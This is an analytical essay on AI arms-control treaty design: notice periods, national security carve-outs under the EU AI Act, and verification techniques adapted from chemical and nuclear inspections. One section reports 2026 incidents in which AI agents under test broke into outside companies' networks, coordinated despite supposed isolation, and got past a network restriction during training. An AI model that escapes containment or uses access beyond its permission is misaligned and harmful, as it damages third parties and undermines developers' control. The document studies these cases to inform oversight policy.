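Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits the compute used in AI training. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up with the leading members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer overtook them. Finke notes that the notice period would need to change if construction became faster. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile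 of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The recommendation addresses a threat from outside the agreement, but a withdrawing state that already had the data centres could start a prohibited training run on the day its notice expired.

### An invented notification for AI chips

In this invented example, a treaty requires each party to declare its advanced AI chips, report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and have the resulting models tested for dangerous abilities. A state wants to move 100,000 of its one million declared chips to a classified defence project for 12 months. One clause of the treaty combines paragraph 14 with the human rights procedure.

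| When | What the state must do | What the treaty's secretariat or reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the move | Report the number and type of chips, the sites they will leave, the dates, the duties it wants to suspend and a general reason | Check that the notice is complete and send it to all parties |
| On the day of the move | Let inspectors record the chips as they leave | Confirm that exactly 100,000 chips left |
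| Before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Inform a small group of testers with security clearance | Agree on the tests and when they will take place |
| Every three months | Report how many chips are working, broken or replaced | Compare the figures with earlier reports |
| After six months | Explain why it still needs the exemption | Have a panel of cleared experts assess necessity and report to the parties |
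| After 12 months | Return the chips and tell the cleared testers about any models it trained | Count the chips. An extension needs a new notice and a vote |

The state may keep the project's location, data and military purpose secret. The clause suspends routine inspections at the classified site and the duty to send other parties details of training runs. It never suspends the duties to test models, protect their weights from theft and report serious accidents. All the state's duties still apply to its other 900,000 chips.

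The testers need to be involved early because, even with an exemption of only 10%, the project could finish a large training run before the first quarterly report. If each of the 100,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the project uses 40% of that capacity, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. At that rate, the project would reach the treaty's threshold in about 29 days. Over 12 months it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations, almost 13 times the threshold.

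Some abuses would leave evidence. If only 96,000 chips came back and the state could not produce the other 4,000 as scrap, the secretariat would treat them as missing. A company with close links to the ministry might release a model that needed more compute than its declared chips could supply. The secretariat could also treat a state's silence as a warning. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared nuclear material. Other governments learned from this that they no longer had the assurance inspections normally gave them, although it did not prove diversion.

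Other abuses would be much harder to detect. The ministry could use its chips for a different secret purpose, or show the testers a weaker model than the one it had trained. The example also assumes that inspectors can establish the original chip count, which is a separate problem.

The comparison with submarine fuel also fails in an important way, because the ministry still has the weights of every model it trained on the chips after it returns them, whereas inspectors can measure the uranium in returned fuel. The clause would therefore have to apply the testing and security duties to those models for as long as anyone keeps a copy. It would also miss some intelligence work. In Project B, where an agency fine-tunes its copy of a company's commercial model, the agency might need so few chips that it never had to give notice.

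### Would notice reveal secrets?

A ministry can object that even a chip count alone helps an adversary. A notice of 100,000 chips reveals the approximate scale of the project, and the date of the notice could suggest when a new model will be ready. A notice about submarine fuel reveals less, because other governments can already see that a country is building submarines.

Governments have accepted comparable disclosures about more dangerous weapons. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged counts of their deployed warheads twice a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Negotiators could let a state report a range, such as 80,000 to 120,000 chips, and give the exact figure only to cleared inspectors. This would hide the exact count from other parties but make it harder for them to notice a small diversion.

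The objection is strongest when the existence of a project is secret. A government with such a project would have to stay out of the treaty, break it or insist on a complete exclusion. Negotiators would also need to say expressly that the minimum notice overrides any right to withhold sensitive information, such as the one in trade law's security exception.

### Would review come too late?

Court review was slow in the human rights cases. Lawless had been free for more than three years when he lost, and the British detainees waited until 2009 for the European Court's judgment. Even the British ruling of December 2004, which led to a change in the law, came three years after the first detentions. In the invented example, a comparable delay would let the ministry train and use many models before anyone ruled on the exemption.

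Paragraph 14 avoids this delay by requiring an arrangement first. But Australia announced its submarine plan in September 2021 and was still negotiating the arrangement in June 2026. Australia can wait because its first submarines are years away, but a defence ministry would probably ignore a procedure that made it wait five years for permission to use its chips. Negotiators could write a standard arrangement into the AI treaty. A state that accepted the standard terms could move its chips after 30 days, and only a state that wanted different terms would have to negotiate.

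Later review would still help in deciding whether to extend a departure, or in establishing that a state had broken the rules. Protection against an accident in the first months would come mainly from the testing and security duties that continue throughout.

### Would a temporary exemption become permanent?

The Northern Irish derogations and the European Court's reluctance to set a time limit give this objection some force. The Court does require governments to keep reviewing whether they still need a measure, and it applies the necessity test more strictly as an emergency subsides. In the British case, it gave weight to Parliament's annual review of the powers. But a government that sincerely believes in a continuing threat can renew its powers after each review.

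Defence projects are even more likely to continue than emergency powers, since armies do not expect to stop needing capable models. Paragraph 14 already allows this, because it limits an exemption only to a period or to particular circumstances. Submarine fuel could therefore remain outside normal safeguards for the decades that a reactor operates. An AI exemption would probably be renewed every 12 months, whatever the drafters intended.

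Other governments would learn more from even a permanent exemption of this kind than from an exclusion for defence, because they would know how many chips each state had moved out of inspection and whether the number was growing. The treaty could also cap each state's total, so a ministry that kept renewing one project would have fewer chips for the next. But with a 10% cap, the invented state could still train a model above the treaty's threshold every month, so a cap on chips could not replace the duty to test each model.

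## Excluding by use or by development when one AI model serves both

When negotiators exempt security work on a general-purpose model, they have to decide which stages of the model's life the exemption covers.

### Two designs and a research exemption

A use-based carve-out exempts particular military or intelligence uses of a model, such as planning an air campaign or breaking into a foreign network. The developer must still meet every duty that applies to training and testing, even if it is a defence ministry.

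A development-based carve-out exempts the training and testing of models by security bodies or their contractors. The treaty's duties on use still apply, so an army could train its model in secret but might have to keep a human in charge of any attack.

The effect of either design also depends on whether the treaty exempts everyone's research before a model is released. The Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act both exempt it, except for some kinds of testing. A company loses this exemption when it releases its model, but a ministry that never releases one may keep it indefinitely. If the treaty also exempts military use, that ministry has no duties at any stage, even though the drafters may have meant to exempt only certain uses.

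### What the EU AI Act excludes

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a binding law, does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army, an agency or a company (Article 2(3)). EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* records that the exclusion also covers the output of AI systems if people in the EU use it only for national security. The exclusion applies without anyone having to invoke it, but the EU's Court of Justice can rule on what it means, whereas the Council of Europe convention names no such reviewer.

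The word "exclusively" makes it harder for a company to claim the exclusion for a product that also has other uses. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers the main combinations of excluded and non-excluded uses.

| Situation | Position under recital 24 |
|---|---|
| An army uses a system built only for military purposes | Outside the Act |
| Somebody uses a military system for civilian or police work, even temporarily | Inside the Act, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies |
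| A company supplies one system for both military and civilian purposes | The company must comply, but a security body's own use stays outside |
| An army adopts a civilian system, with or without changing it | The army's use is outside the Act |

The recital therefore treats the supplier of a mixed system differently from its military user. In Project B, the invented company that sells one model to banks and to an intelligence agency would have to comply, but the agency could use its copy freely.

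The recital justifies excluding national security on the ground that the EU's founding treaties make it the sole responsibility of the member states. For defence, it describes public international law as the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That reason fits military operations better than model training, since the laws of war require many states to review new weapons but not to test whether a model could evade its developer's control. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) warns that leaving exclusively military systems unregulated could greatly increase geopolitical risks, and suggests the Act's risk categories as a guide for a separate military agreement.

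### Duties that apply to the model itself

The Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot, from the general-purpose model inside it. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes that Article 2(3) mentions only systems, while the two research exemptions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the Act therefore does not exclude a model trained for an army. This probably matters little for Project A, in which a ministry trains its own model in secret, because the duties on models fall on providers that place them on the EU market. Article 2(3) also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched.

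A company that markets a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model among the systemic risks. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). Because the presumption depends on compute, a company cannot avoid it by adding a military customer to its civilian ones.

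The European Commission treats fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission never counts further training by the original provider as creating a new model. Anyone else becomes the provider of a new model only if their modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, their duties cover only the modification.

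### Cases that lawyers have not settled

The Act covers police work but not national security. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, the difficulty of separating national from public security will probably limit the exclusion in practice, and the exclusion conflicts with earlier case law. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied to telecoms companies when a government ordered them to pass data to its intelligence services. Article 2(3) excludes national security work even when a company does it, so a future judgment might narrow the clause.

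In a comment on an early draft, ECNL (2022) asked whether the Act would cover a system that a company developed on its own initiative to sell only to armies. The final wording seems to exclude such a system, because the exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity. The text is less clear on ECNL's other question, whether peacekeeping and conflict prevention count as military activities.

Whether the Act covers internal use is uncertain even for civilian companies. The Commission's page *Scope and objectives* places pre-release research and development outside the Act, but a company may use an unreleased model internally for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that if the Act covers such models, companies that signed its code of practice will have to evaluate them for the ability to automate AI research. If it does not, a company could develop and use a model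 with that ability without any evaluation under the Act.

Under the EU's proposed decision to join the Council of Europe convention, the Commission should also not discuss or take a position on national security AI at meetings of the parties. If other parties did the same, the convention's members would have no forum to settle what its exclusion covers.

### The two projects in numbers

Suppose the base model in both invented projects takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the classified fine-tuning run takes 1% of that, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the 100,000 chips from the earlier notification example, the base run would last about 145 days and the fine-tuning about 35 hours.

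A hypothetical treaty requires developers to report and test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning. It also requires a human to approve any attack or intrusion that a model plans. The table shows which steps the treaty would cover under each carve-out design, and under a use-based carve-out combined with a general research exemption.

| Step | Use-based carve-out | Development-based carve-out | Use-based carve-out with research exemption |
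|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ministry trains the base model | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| A: the ministry fine-tunes it | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| A: the ministry plans attacks with it | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| B: the company trains the base model | Covered | Covered | Exempt until release |
| B: the company sells it to banks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B: the agency fine-tunes its copy | Covered | Exempt | Probably exempt |
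| B: the agency breaks into networks with it | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

Each project uses 5.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A use-based carve-out keeps all of this compute under the treaty, while a development-based one keeps none of Project A's and 99% of Project B's. The excluded 1% of Project B could be the most dangerous part, because the agency uses it to train the model on its secret files. If the research exemption is added, the treaty covers nothing in Project A.

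The result also depends on counting the fine-tuning run together with the base run. The fine-tuning run alone is a twentieth of the treaty's threshold, so the treaty would not cover it under any design.

EU rules normally treat a modifier as a provider if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's compute, which here is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The agency's run is far smaller, so it would not make the agency a provider even without the security exclusion. But if a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains, the limit for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the agency's run exceeds. A civilian firm doing the same fine-tuning could therefore become a provider just because the original company kept its compute figure secret.

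### Relabelling a training run

Suppose the company in Project B signs a contract with a defence ministry before training begins. The ministry pays for the base run and receives the first copy, and the company keeps the right to sell the model later. Under a development-based carve-out, the company is now training "for" a security body, so the share of compute covered by the treaty falls from 99% to zero, even though the chips, data and finished weights are the same.

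Negotiators could adopt the EU's word "exclusively" and exempt a training run only if it has no civilian purpose. The company would then have to give up its civilian market to claim the exemption. But it could also declare a purely military purpose, finish training and sell the model to civilian customers afterwards. Under the EU's rule, whoever puts a military system to civilian use is responsible for its compliance, so somebody would have to check the model before banks relied on it. That check would come too late for anything that went wrong during the 145 days of training.

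Under a use-based carve-out, the company can't avoid the duty to test by signing a contract with the ministry, because the duty applies no matter who ordered the training run. The ministry and the company could still disagree about which of them owed the duty, so the treaty would have to name one, probably whoever controlled the data centre.

Governments can also treat a commercial model as a security matter. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic had launched one of them for general use three days earlier. It suspended access for all its customers because cutting off only foreign nationals would have been difficult. Although the directive did not turn the models into military systems, a government that considered them essential to national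 security might claim that their training was essential too.

### Harm before deployment in 2026

In 2026 several developers reported that AI agents, models that act through software tools, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In July, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

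KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar failures at other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported that an outside security firm's misconfigured test had given its Muse model internet access, and that the model had hacked another company. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May.

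OpenAI also reported an incident during training. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the training run. Transluce, a research laboratory, later described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

These cases are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its developer puts it to its intended use. They are weaker evidence about training in general, because most of the models were taking tests of their hacking ability and so had the tools and a reason to attack something. None of the reports describes a developer permanently losing control of a model.

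Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced it, and Google made its disclosure after the Wall Street Journal inquired. If a ministry's model hacked a company or agency, the victim might notice the intrusion but struggle to trace it, and reporters would find it much harder to ask about a classified test. Under a development-based carve-out, the ministry would have no treaty duty to warn anyone.

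A defence ministry could plausibly reply that it isolates its classified networks better than companies do, and physical separation from the internet would probably have prevented several of these incidents. But METR's account describes agents that were supposed to be isolated, so other governments would have reason to want more than the ministry's assurance. The commercial developers also had to answer to customers and investors. OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A ministry in an arms race may find such delays harder to accept.

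The AI Act's wording leaves unclear whether its research exemption would have covered these tests. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that accidentally reaches the internet does not clearly fit this definition. Negotiators could avoid this doubt by exempting research only while the model has no route to outside systems.

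### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how much the civilian and military markets overlap. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The department has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, since March 2025, and in July 2025 it agreed to a contract worth up to $200 million.

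The terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on defence systems. Or he might use emergency production powers to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

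Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets by itself, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. It offered to help the department switch suppliers. The department held that the armed forces, not a vendor, decide which lawful operations to carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended this view for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. He argued that a supplier is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

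Two courts have reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access Claude once the department had installed it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. It found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant to the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

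The appeals ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

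A commercial settlement looks less likely. In October Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the department, ruled out Anthropic's return, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Yet the California court noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model in a range of sensitive settings. A government can distrust a supplier and still want its technology, because few companies can train a comparable model.

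According to the court record, Anthropic's limits on military use were only contractual. The company could not directly see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. But the appeals court was concerned about restrictions that Anthropic might build into the model itself during development. Training partly determines what a model will later refuse to do, so a rule about either development or use can affect the other.

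### The case for exempting uses

A use-based carve-out leaves governments free to decide how their armed forces fight, the freedom the Pentagon insisted on. It keeps the duties on training and testing, where the 2026 incidents arose, so relabelling a model as military would not remove them. The same duties apply to a ministry and a company that create the same risk.

Defence ministries can object that even rules on testing would expose their capabilities. If a test showed that a model could break into a certain kind of network, a rival that learned this would know what to repair. A poor result would reveal a weakness, and the testers would become targets for spies. According to RUSI, outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, which would probably increase the risk of leaks.

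Recent American policy suggests that governments take this concern seriously. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of commercial models that meet a classified threshold, before anyone else outside the company gets access. Since the United States keeps the threshold secret even for commercial models, it is unlikely to share test results for its own military models with China. The EU is more open about civilian models, and its published law empowers the AI Office to demand information about them and evaluate them.

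The objection is strong against publishing results or letting foreign testers examine a model freely, but much weaker against a duty to test, because a ministry needs to know whether its model is reliable and under control, and its own cleared staff could run the tests. Other governments would still have to be convinced that the tests took place, which requires a way to check classified work without revealing its content.

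### The case for exempting development

A development-based carve-out protects the secrets that ministries guard most closely, including their training data, methods and unfinished models. Governments may find it easier to join a treaty on these terms. The American and Chinese statements on human control, for example, limit how AI is used without opening any laboratory to inspection. Supporters can also argue that rules on use address the decisions that kill people, whereas the risk addressed by rules on training may never materialise.

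This design would work better if armies trained their own models from scratch. *Mind the Gap* (2024) proposes something similar for a different reason. It argues that the personal data in commercial models makes it a security risk to reuse them for military purposes, and that military AI may need to be insulated from them. Negotiators could then draw the line between two sets of data centres. But separation would be expensive, and ministries would have to give up commercial models in which companies have invested vast sums. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" while threatening to ban it, so the Pentagon at least seems unlikely to want less access to commercial AI.

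The main weakness of a development-based carve-out is that it leaves the treaty with duties on use, which are the hardest to check. If Anthropic could not see how its own customer used Claude Gov, a foreign government would have little chance of learning whether an officer had approved each operation. Large training runs leave more evidence because they need months of computing in big data centres. A use-based carve-out is therefore the better design for risks that arise during training and testing, provided that the treaty has no general research exemption.

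## Covering classified AI programmes without full disclosure

If a treaty's rules on training and testing AI still apply to a defence ministry, other governments will want evidence that the ministry follows them, even though its programmes are classified. Arms control inspectors have faced the same problem at chemical plants and warhead stores, and researchers have started to adapt their techniques to AI.

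### What inspectors need and what ministries hide

An inspecting state needs to know only whether the ministry followed a rule, but a full answer to almost any question about a model would help a rival build, steal or defend against it.

| Rule | What the inspecting state needs to know | What the host wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether there are others | Locations, and which agency uses each site |
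| Keep training runs below a limit | Whether the total compute stayed below it | The training data and methods |
| Test each model before use | Whether somebody ran the agreed tests on this model, and whether it passed | The weights, and what the model can and can't do |
| Leave military use to the ministry | Nothing | The missions |

The IAEA set out the same two requirements when it prepared to check plutonium from American and Russian weapons. Its methods had to allow "credible and independent conclusions", but neither state could let the agency learn how to design or make a weapon.

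### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory, even one that the other party never declared. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors, unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop an abusive request. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the procedure, which has a time limit for almost every step.

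| Time from the inspectors' arrival in the country | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect |
| Within 12 hours after | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary that the requesting state drew, or proposes a wider one |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
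| Within 108 hours | The host gives the inspectors access inside |

The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Inside the boundary the inspectors have managed access, meaning they negotiate with the host over what they may see and do. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may let the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of opening every one.

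The host may also take any measures "necessary to protect national security", but it may not use them to conceal a breach of the convention. If it closes off a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the room is unrelated to the suspected breach. Managed access differs from the carve-outs in earlier sections because it limits what inspectors see without suspending any of the host's duties. The American statute that lets a President refuse an inspection has no basis in these rules.

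Nobody knows how well the procedure would work. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have instead asked for missions outside this procedure, in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Preparations are also incomplete. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not named the points of entry inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies.

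The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations. But the United States has accused other parties of breaches without requesting an inspection, which suggests that governments find a request politically difficult or doubt that it would settle the matter. An AI treaty could reduce the political difficulty by also choosing some sites at random each year, so that an inspection would not amount to an accusation.

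The timing would need to change too. Under the chemical rules, a host can know which site will be inspected five days before inspectors enter. Chemical residues may last that long, but a data centre may hold no physical trace of a training run that ended a week earlier. An 84-hour visit would also cover only about 2% of a 145-day run like that of Project A, the defence ministry's secret frontier model. Inspectors would therefore depend on records that the treaty had required the ministry to keep from the beginning.

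### Restricted areas in the nuclear test ban treaty

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, limits how much land a host may close off to inspectors. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, according to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website. The treaty text from CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for these inspections, lets the host declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, or 5% of the largest possible inspection area.

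Inspectors may place instruments along the boundary of a restricted site and look at the open ground inside. If they show credibly that they cannot finish their work from outside, the host must admit some of them for specific tasks. But the treaty gives the host the final decision on any access, "taking into account its obligations". The host could therefore still keep inspectors out, though doing so without good reason would probably breach the treaty.

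Area is the wrong measure for AI, since 4 square kilometres could contain an entire large data centre. Negotiators could limit the number of chips in restricted rooms instead. In Project A, a 5% limit would allow the ministry to keep 5,000 of its 100,000 chips in such rooms. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, these could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, below the invented treaty's reporting threshold of 10²⁶. They could still complete the ministry's classified fine-tuning in 29 days.

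The limit would have to be a fixed number of chips for the whole country. A 5% limit would allow a state with a million chips 50,000, enough to pass the threshold six times in a year.

### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

An Additional Protocol gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access than a standard safeguards agreement. The United States signed one in 1998. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Additional Protocol*, the US text is nearly identical to the model for states without nuclear weapons, except for an article exempting activities of "direct national security significance".

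According to the State Department's analysis for the Senate, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States has "sole discretion" to decide whether an activity qualifies for this exemption, and the department or agency concerned makes the decision. The IAEA "knows and accepts" that the country will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at civilian locations. The United States may also use managed access to protect its security work, a right that states without nuclear weapons do not have.

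This exclusion is tolerable because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. The American protocol contains no promise to disarm, so the exclusion does not hide a breach of one. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that the American protocol has a very different purpose from the model protocol, despite the similar wording. The State Department wanted to show other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The department credits the American signature with persuading many of them to join early. By March 2002, 61 states had signed protocols.

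If a frontier AI treaty applied the same limits to ministries and companies, however, the ministry in Project A could use a copy of the American clause to hide the training run that the treaty restricted, and nobody could question its decision. The clause might still persuade governments to join, as it did for nuclear inspections, but they would learn mainly about each other's civilian work.

### Rules for what inspectors learn

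Confidentiality rules control what inspectors do with the information that managed access lets them see. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the convention has a separate annex on confidential information that is as binding as its main articles.

The report on a challenge inspection describes the inspectors' activities and findings in general terms. Details about the suspected breach go into an appendix that stays with the OPCW's staff. The host receives a draft within 20 days of the inspection and may identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the staff decide whether to remove it. The report must also assess how much access the host gave, so other governments learn how far it cooperated even if they never learn what was in a closed room.

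An AI treaty could list the locations of military data centres in a classified annex that only a few cleared members of the treaty's secretariat could read. Other governments would see the number of entries and perhaps the total number of chips.

### A yes-or-no answer about plutonium

The Trilateral Initiative developed a way to inspect an object without seeing it. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on checks for plutonium from weapons programmes, according to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016). They held 98 joint events (*The Trilateral Initiative*, 2014). Ordinary measuring instruments would have shown inspectors classified details, so the experts surrounded the instruments with an information barrier. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how the barrier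 worked.

1. The host puts a sealed container inside a shielded enclosure.
2. One detector measures gamma rays and another counts neutrons.
3. A simple computer answers three questions. Is there plutonium in the container? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1? Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum?
4. The inspector sees only a yes or a no.

The computer has no hard drive and keeps classified data in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone interferes with the system during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power. The inspector can also test the same instruments beforehand on unclassified plutonium with all the raw data visible, which gives the inspector some reason to trust the result of the secret measurement.

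Two American prototypes showed that the idea could work, but that trust was hard to establish. The prototypes sometimes failed only in secure mode, when nobody could see diagnostic information, so engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. The inspector could not calibrate the equipment on real weapon components, because measuring them openly would have revealed secrets. Langner and colleagues proposed extensive testing, simulations and a private display on which the host could read error codes.

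VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* counts the method among the project's most important results. The obstacle to using it was political. Shea (2001) acknowledged in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties still had no legal commitment to use it, and work under the initiative stopped when American and Russian priorities changed. Scientists continued to develop the equipment and demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

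The yes-or-no answer about a quantity is the easiest part to copy for AI. A device could report whether a training run had exceeded a compute limit without revealing the data or the weights. Whether a model is dangerous is harder to determine, because experts have no measurement equivalent to the plutonium ratio that would settle it.

### The same techniques in a data centre

Each of these techniques has a possible counterpart for AI.

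| Technique for AI | What the ministry provides | What other governments learn |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Chip counts, with locations in a classified annex | How many chips the treaty covers |
| Sealed declarations | A record of each training run, which inspectors open only after a challenge | Nothing at first, then whether the record matches the evidence |
| Managed access | Entry to the computer halls, with screens off and some equipment covered | Whether the declared chips are there |
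| Cleared national inspectors | The model, for testing by citizens with security clearance | A certificate that it passed or failed |
| Hardware or network checks | Readings from devices on the chips or the cables between them | Whether a run exceeded the limit |

A sealed declaration can use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The ministry keeps the file, perhaps a log of the training run, and gives only the fingerprint to the treaty's secretariat. In practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. If the ministry later opens the file to inspectors, they can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered it. The method does not show that the log was accurate when the ministry wrote it, so inspectors would need other evidence to compare it with.

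National inspectors would protect secrets better than foreign ones, but they work for the state under inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the inspected state and the requesting state from challenge inspection teams.

### What is ready and what needs development

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. The paper identifies six largely independent approaches. The three technical ones are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

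Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take a similar view of the technology but put more weight on physical access. They argue that inspectors who can enter a data centre can often make up for missing technical tools. The table combines both reports' judgments.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Possible at once, if governments allow access |
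| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Fairly simple, with precedents, but of uncertain effect |
| Limits on the data that can enter or leave a group of chips | Whether the group could take part in a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus access |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip is doing its declared work | Less than two years to design and test one version, then fitting to existing chips |
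| Power meters, with parts of the work repeated on a trusted computer | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and needs computers that both sides trust |
| Security features inside the chip | Which program ran, and on which model | Some versions are common, but current chips may not resist a determined state |

The secure processor belongs to a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A tamper-resistant case would protect the processor, which could compare the contents of a chip's memory with the work the owner had declared. The estimate of less than two years covers design and testing, but not the time governments would need to agree on a design or fit it to hundreds of thousands of chips.

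Scher and Thiergart expect that most of the methods they examined need years of research before anyone can use them. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues still warned that states could probably get around the technical methods until research had progressed substantially, and that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of them. But they found a plausible way to address every practical problem they identified. Their optimism about eventual success is a judgment informed by 18 expert interviews rather than by tests, and their paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

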